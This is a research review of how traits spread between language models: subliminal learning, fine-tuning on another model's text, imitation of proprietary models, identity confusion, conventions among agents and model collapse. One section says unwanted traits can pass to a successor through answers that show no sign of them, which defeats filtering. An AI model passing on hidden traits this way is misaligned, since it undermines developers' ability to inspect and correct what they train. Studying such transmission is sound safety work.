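Fine-tuning adjusts a model most strongly on tokens it doesn't expect, so unfamiliar writing could produce both the stronger habit and the damage. Another of their experiments offers some support. Qwen3-32B scored 48% on GPQA after training on Claude's demonstrations of the philosophy of impermanence. When the researchers ignored the 5% of Claude's tokens that Qwen had found least likely, it scored 63% and still took the harmful action in only about 4% of trials. When they trained all the model's weights, the score improved less, from about 51% to 57%. Much of the damage seems to come from a small share of unfamiliar tokens, which can be left out of training without the model losing the habit.

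The effect of authorship is even clearer in the generic requests mixed into that training. The trained model scored 71.7% on GPQA when Qwen had answered those requests itself, and 38.9% when Sonnet had answered them. The harmful behaviour stayed below 2% either way. The model trained on Sonnet's answers reached a final answer on only about half of the science questions, compared with 99% for the model trained on Qwen's, so part of its lower score came from not finishing its answers.

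Off-model text may damage something narrower than general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, there was no clear difference between the learner's rewrites and GPT-4.1's, and on a set of maths problems both lowered the model's performance by a similar amount. The harm appears mainly on questions that need long reasoning, where it may matter more that the model can think in its usual way.

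### Relatives among people and models

Parents and children share genes as well as a home, but children can only pick up culture from what they see or hear. If Ana's father loves owls, she can pick up the interest from his bookshelves or from the walks he takes her on, but not from hearing him read out random numbers, however closely they are related. Subliminal learning therefore has no good equivalent in human culture. It resembles genetic inheritance in that it depends on a shared internal structure, and teaching in that the learner has to study what the teacher produced.

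This limits how well a developer can filter what a predecessor passes on. If the successor starts from the same weights as the predecessor, answers that show no sign of an unwanted trait might still transmit it. The risk should be smaller if the successor has a new base model, since transfer through numbers was much weaker between different models.

The effect of the learner's own style is closer to something people experience. Ana may find her father's recipe easier to follow than the retired baker's because he uses the words she grew up with. But the baker could learn those words, and a cousin who grew up abroad might not know them. For Ana, as for Qwen3.5-4B, the advantage comes from familiarity, which often goes with kinship but doesn't require it.

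Contractors share no weights with the learner, so they can't pass on a preference through accidental connections that both have inherited. They can teach only what is in their words, including small habits that nobody asked for. A preference might still have an effect indirectly. For example, a contractor who loves cats might choose the number nine slightly too often, and a model that had learned to associate cats with nine from human writing might respond to it. This is only a guess, since the experiments above all used models as teachers, and the weak transfer between unrelated models suggests that any such effect would be small.

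Contractors' demonstrations are always off-model, but they may not always do as much damage as Sonnet's. InstructGPT started from a base model, which had no established way of reasoning as an assistant for the demonstrations to disturb. Qwen3-32B already reasons at length in its own style, and a contractor's short, direct answer could be much less familiar to it. A developer could check this before training by comparing the probability the learner assigns to the contractor's answers with the probability it assigns to its own.

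If the contractor's answers were very unfamiliar to the learner, it could rewrite them, as it rewrote GPT-4.1's. The results for Qwen3.5-4B suggest that this would protect more of the learner's ability but weaken the habit somewhat. Rewriting would also remove much of the contractor's phrasing, probably including any preference for "perhaps" over "maybe", but it would keep the tact that the instructions called for.

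## Do traits copied between models turn over faster than inherited ones?

Experiments on wash-out and subliminal learning follow one learner at a time, but the theory predicts how fast traits spread or disappear in a population. To test this prediction on language models, we can treat every released model as a member of the population. A model inherits a trait if the trait comes from an earlier model in its own line, through that model's weights or answers. It copies a trait if the trait comes from training on the output of a model outside that line. If the theory applies to language models, the share of models with a copied trait should change faster than the share with an inherited one.

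### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) presents family trees drawn from records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The trees rely on uploaders of fine-tuned models, who can record which model they started from. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants, and some lines of descent ran to nearly 40 generations.

They measured similarity by comparing the models' metadata, which are labels for things like licence, languages, task and software library. They counted the terms in each model's labels, gave rarer terms more weight, and scored how closely two models matched from 0 to 1. Other ways of comparing the text gave broadly similar results, as did comparing the models' documentation. They didn't run the models, so the scores don't directly measure behaviour.

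Members of a family were more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than either was like the parent. Random changes wouldn't produce this. Suppose each child changes a given label with probability $m$, and every child that changes it picks the same new one. A child then matches its parent with probability $1-m$, while two siblings match if both keep the old label or both change it, with probability

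$$(1-m)^2 + m^2.$$

A child matches its sibling 68% of the time at both $m = 0.2$ and $m = 0.8$, but it matches its parent 80% of the time at $m = 0.2$ and only 20% at $m = 0.8$. Siblings match each other more often than they match their parent only if $m$ is above one half, so in at least some families, most children must be making the same changes.

Licences changed in 15% of about 320,000 recorded steps from parent to child model, and tasks changed in 23%. Most changes went in consistent directions, with licences tending to move from restrictive company terms to permissive ones and lists of supported languages shrinking towards English alone. If these rates were the same at every step, half of all lines would lose their original licence after about four generations and their original task in fewer than three.

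These rates are high for inherited traits, but developers usually fine-tune a model because they want it to be different. Models fine-tuned from the same parent for similar purposes can therefore resemble each other more than they resemble the parent.

However, the result is weak evidence about cultural traits because a model's licence is chosen by a person, not learned by the model. The rates are also per step, and a step could take a day or two years. The trees leave out closed models and unrecorded relationships. They also link models by weights, so a model trained on a rival's answers still appears under its own base model, and we can't compare inheritance with copying.

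### Copying a rival's answers

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained three base models, with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, to copy ChatGPT by fine-tuning them on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated the best copies' answers as equal or better about 70% of the time.

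On standard tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Training on more ChatGPT conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did. One copy explained a machine-learning method with ChatGPT's usual opening overview, list of differences and closing summary, but got the content completely wrong.

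Ability did transfer when the training targeted a narrow skill. A model trained on 6,000 factual questions and answers from ChatGPT improved greatly on questions of the same kind. One round of fine-tuning can therefore pass a style or a narrow skill between unrelated models, but broad ability in these experiments came mostly from the base model.

These results are from 2023, and developers now take the copying of ability more seriously. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) cites an Anthropic report from the same year about a large-scale attempt to extract capabilities from models to train competing ones. Neither that report nor the 2023 experiments show how fast copied traits turn over, which would require knowing whether the next release still had them.

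### Models that name the wrong maker

A model that names the wrong company as its maker may have learned the claim from that company's models. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls this identity confusion. In early cases it lists, ByteDance's Seed identified itself as GPT, and Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer.

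A model that calls itself ChatGPT may have picked up the name in pretraining, because the web contains a lot of text by and about ChatGPT. The mistake therefore doesn't prove that the developer deliberately trained on a rival's answers. GPT-4 sometimes said it was GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which it could have inherited from its predecessors' answers or learned from text written before GPT-4 existed.

Krishna and Jain tested 16 models in 90 or 120 conversations each, with questions meant to draw out mistakes about their identity, so the error rates are probably much higher than ordinary users would see. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a wrong identity in 82% of conversations, while the rate was close to zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Nano, xAI's Grok-4.1-fast and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Models that got their maker wrong mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

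Krishna and Jain tested two successive releases from each of three model families. The rate fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus, and by much less between the two MiniMax models. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring the turnover of a copied trait, and it fits the prediction that such traits disappear quickly.

But Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers trained the later models to identify themselves correctly. A chatbot that identifies itself as a competitor's embarrasses its developer, who can correct it with targeted examples. Other habits from the same source, such as a favourite phrase, might remain because nobody minded them. The speed of turnover may then reflect how much the developer disliked the trait, just as it reflected catchiness and looseness for "wicked" and "grand".

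Another model judged the conversations without human labels, and when Krishna and Jain checked a sample, they found that the model was inconsistent about whether claims were direct or hedged. They describe their evidence as correlational. The percentages are shares of one model's conversations, not of a population of models.

### Models from two countries

If models inherited traits mainly within separate lines, we might expect Chinese and American models to keep different cultural habits. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models from Baidu and OpenAI for such differences. They ran eight tasks on which East Asians and North Americans tend to differ, each 100 times per model in both Chinese and English.

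One task asks which two of three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, go together. East Asian participants more often pair the seagull with the sky, because seagulls fly in the sky, and Americans more often pair the two animals. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8.1 for relational pairing and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored 6.0, the reverse of the human pattern. OpenAI's image generator also put more objects in its landscapes than Baidu's did, which is more typical of East Asian drawings. Some results matched the human pattern. When asked to show success, Baidu's image generator produced calm positive scenes 41 times and OpenAI's did so twice.

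Hu and colleagues conclude that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its cultural pattern. They suggest that overlapping web data and similar preference training push models towards the same behaviour. However, the two companies' models often differed a great deal, though not in the direction human studies would predict. With only one company per country, we also can't separate the effect of the country from that of the company. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they compared models at one time and didn't test successive versions, so their results don't show how fast any of the models change.

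### Conventions that form in conversation

Models can also learn from each other without any change to their weights. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions, and the instructions didn't mention a larger group.

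With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds. The agents are contemporaries, so this is horizontal transmission, and it was fast.

Once a group had agreed, however, the convention lasted indefinitely because every partner kept using it, not because individual agents held on to it. After five meetings with partners who used a different letter, an agent would have no record of the old one. Peers can therefore replace a trait quickly when they disagree and preserve it when they agree, just as a town's older bakers can preserve a method by all teaching it.

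To see how easily a settled convention could change, the researchers added agents that always used a different letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67% (16 agents in 24), depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In similar experiments with people, about 25% was enough. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one of two letters even when no such agents were added.

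Some letters gained an advantage only once agents had interacted. Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked M over Q about 51% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. By the third interaction they picked M about 56% of the time, because they responded differently to the same history when the letters were swapped. Small differences like this accumulated until the group favoured M.

Ashery and colleagues did measure speed, but in rounds of a game rather than across releases.

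Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, studied agents whose weights do change, although these are small neural networks rather than language models. One agent names an object with a symbol, another guesses which object it means, and they learn from the result. Over many exchanges the agents came to share symbols. The more they agreed on a language, the easier it was to learn, so agreement among peers could also make a trait easier to pass on to newcomers. Toquebiau and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments in which one network taught the next, which they call vertical transmission. Running both designs with the same small networks would take little compute and would allow a comparison of how fast traits turn over in each.

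### Ten generations of learning from one parent

Models that train repeatedly on model-written text tend to lose variety, a problem known as model collapse. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied it as a chain of learners. A model wrote 50,000 passages, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. That copy wrote the next 50,000 passages, and so on for ten generations. They ran the chain five times in each condition, with both LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

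Every generation started from the same base model, so changes could accumulate only in the text, as if every child in a family had identical genes and learned from a single parent. Some chains passed on all of the text, some passed on a random 70%, and others passed on the 70% that another model scored highest on tests of whether a reader could recover the passage's content.

Rare traits disappeared first. In the LLaMA-2 chains that kept all the text, irregular verb forms fell by about 43% over ten generations. "Wrung" gave way to "wringed" by the third generation, but "went" largely survived to the tenth. Among the 50 kinds of sentence pattern tracked, rhetorical questions and others that depend on context lasted 4.2 generations on average, while basic grammatical patterns lasted 8.7.

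The diversity of the rarest quarter of patterns fell to 32% of its starting level, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. If the decline were steady, diversity would halve about every 6 generations for the rarest patterns and every 54 for the most common. Both groups passed down the same line in the same way, so the mode of transmission can't explain this ninefold difference in speed. How often a pattern appeared in the text seems to matter far more.

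Choosing which text to pass on also mattered. Guo and colleagues scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, and the score started at 0.41.

| Text passed on | Score after ten generations |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.31 |
| A random 70% | 0.33 |
| The 70% that scored best for content | 0.48 |

With no filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation before falling. Chains that began with artificially regular text started higher, at 0.52, but ended at 0.33. After ten generations, the starting text affected the score much less than the learner's own tendencies and the filter did. Similarly, when a developer keeps only some of a predecessor's answers, that selection can preserve or change a trait whatever the mode of transmission.

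The paper's Zipf exponent, which describes how steeply frequency falls from common words to rare ones, is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues treat its drop from 1.07 to 0.82 as a sign of a narrower vocabulary, but a lower exponent usually means that words are used more evenly, which would suggest the opposite. The researchers note that they tested only fairly small models and studied sentence patterns only in English.

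Researchers can measure the speed of change directly in these chains, but only for learning from one parent. To compare this with peer learning, they could run several chains side by side and give some of them a share of their neighbours' passages. This exchange might not simply speed up change, because a neighbour's passages could restore a pattern that a chain had lost, much as real data restores variety in Gilestro's model. It could make the chains more alike while slowing the loss of rare patterns.

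### Measuring the half-life of a trait

The evidence so far uses different units and often doesn't measure speed at all.

| Source | What the researchers measured | Does it show speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Labels that differ between parent and child | Per step of descent, but not for behaviour |
| Gudibande and colleagues | Style and ability after copying | No, only that traits can spread |
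| Krishna and Jain | Wrong claims in successive releases | Roughly, for one trait in three families |
| Hu and colleagues | Differences between two companies' models | No |
| Ashery and colleagues | Rounds until agents agree | Yes, but without changes to weights |
| Guo and colleagues | Traits remaining after each generation | Yes, but only with one parent |

What is missing is a measure that applies equally to inherited and copied traits. One option is a half-life, the number of successive releases after which half of the model lines that had a trait have lost it. If a share $\ell$ of the remaining lines loses the trait at each release, the half-life is

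$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\ell)}.$$

A trait that 10% of lines lose at each release has a half-life of about 6.6 releases, and one that half of them lose has a half-life of one release. If companies released a model every four months, these half-lives would be about 26 months and 4 months. Reporting half-lives in both releases and months would show whether a trait disappears quickly because it is easy to lose or because developers release models often.

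Comparing half-lives calculated from the existing figures would be misleading, even with the same formula. The fall in wrong claims by Kimi models gives a half-life of 0.4 releases, while licences on Hugging Face have a half-life of about four steps. The first figure comes from the answers of one pair of models and the second from labels that people chose.

Researchers would also have to find out where each trait came from. A trait comes from the base model if it is present before fine-tuning, and from the demonstrations if it appears only after fine-tuning on them. If another company's model wrote the demonstrations, the developer could train a second copy of the base model on demonstrations from another source and see whether the trait still appears. Outsiders could do this only if the developer has published the base model and the training data.

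Researchers should analyze traits from the base model separately because developers don't replace the base at every release. A habit might survive five releases built on the same base, then vanish from all of that company's models when the sixth uses a new one. An average loss rate would make this look like gradual decline. Some model lines end before they lose a trait, and researchers should count the trait as unknown after the last release, not as lost.

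There may be too few companies to get a clear answer. If 30% of 20 model lines lost an inherited trait at the next release and 50% of another 20 lost a copied one, the gap could easily be chance. Measuring many traits per line would help, but less than if the traits changed independently. Jansson describes cultural traits as often evolving in packages, so a model that stops using one phrase copied from a rival may drop several others at the same time.

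Researchers testing this should track traits that developers have little reason to correct, such as how often a model writes "wait" while reasoning. They would also have to decide whether to count models or the people who use them, because a habit could disappear from most models and still be in the one that most people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that only 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models two or more steps from their base, so long lines of descent account for little of what people download.

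Under the theory, traits from the base model should have the longest half-lives and traits copied from rivals the shortest. Even if the data fit this pattern, the large amount of pretraining text could be the reason. Researchers would therefore need to compare traits that were equally common in models when measurements began. For closed models, they would also have to collect answers at every release, because outsiders can't test a model after its developer retires it.
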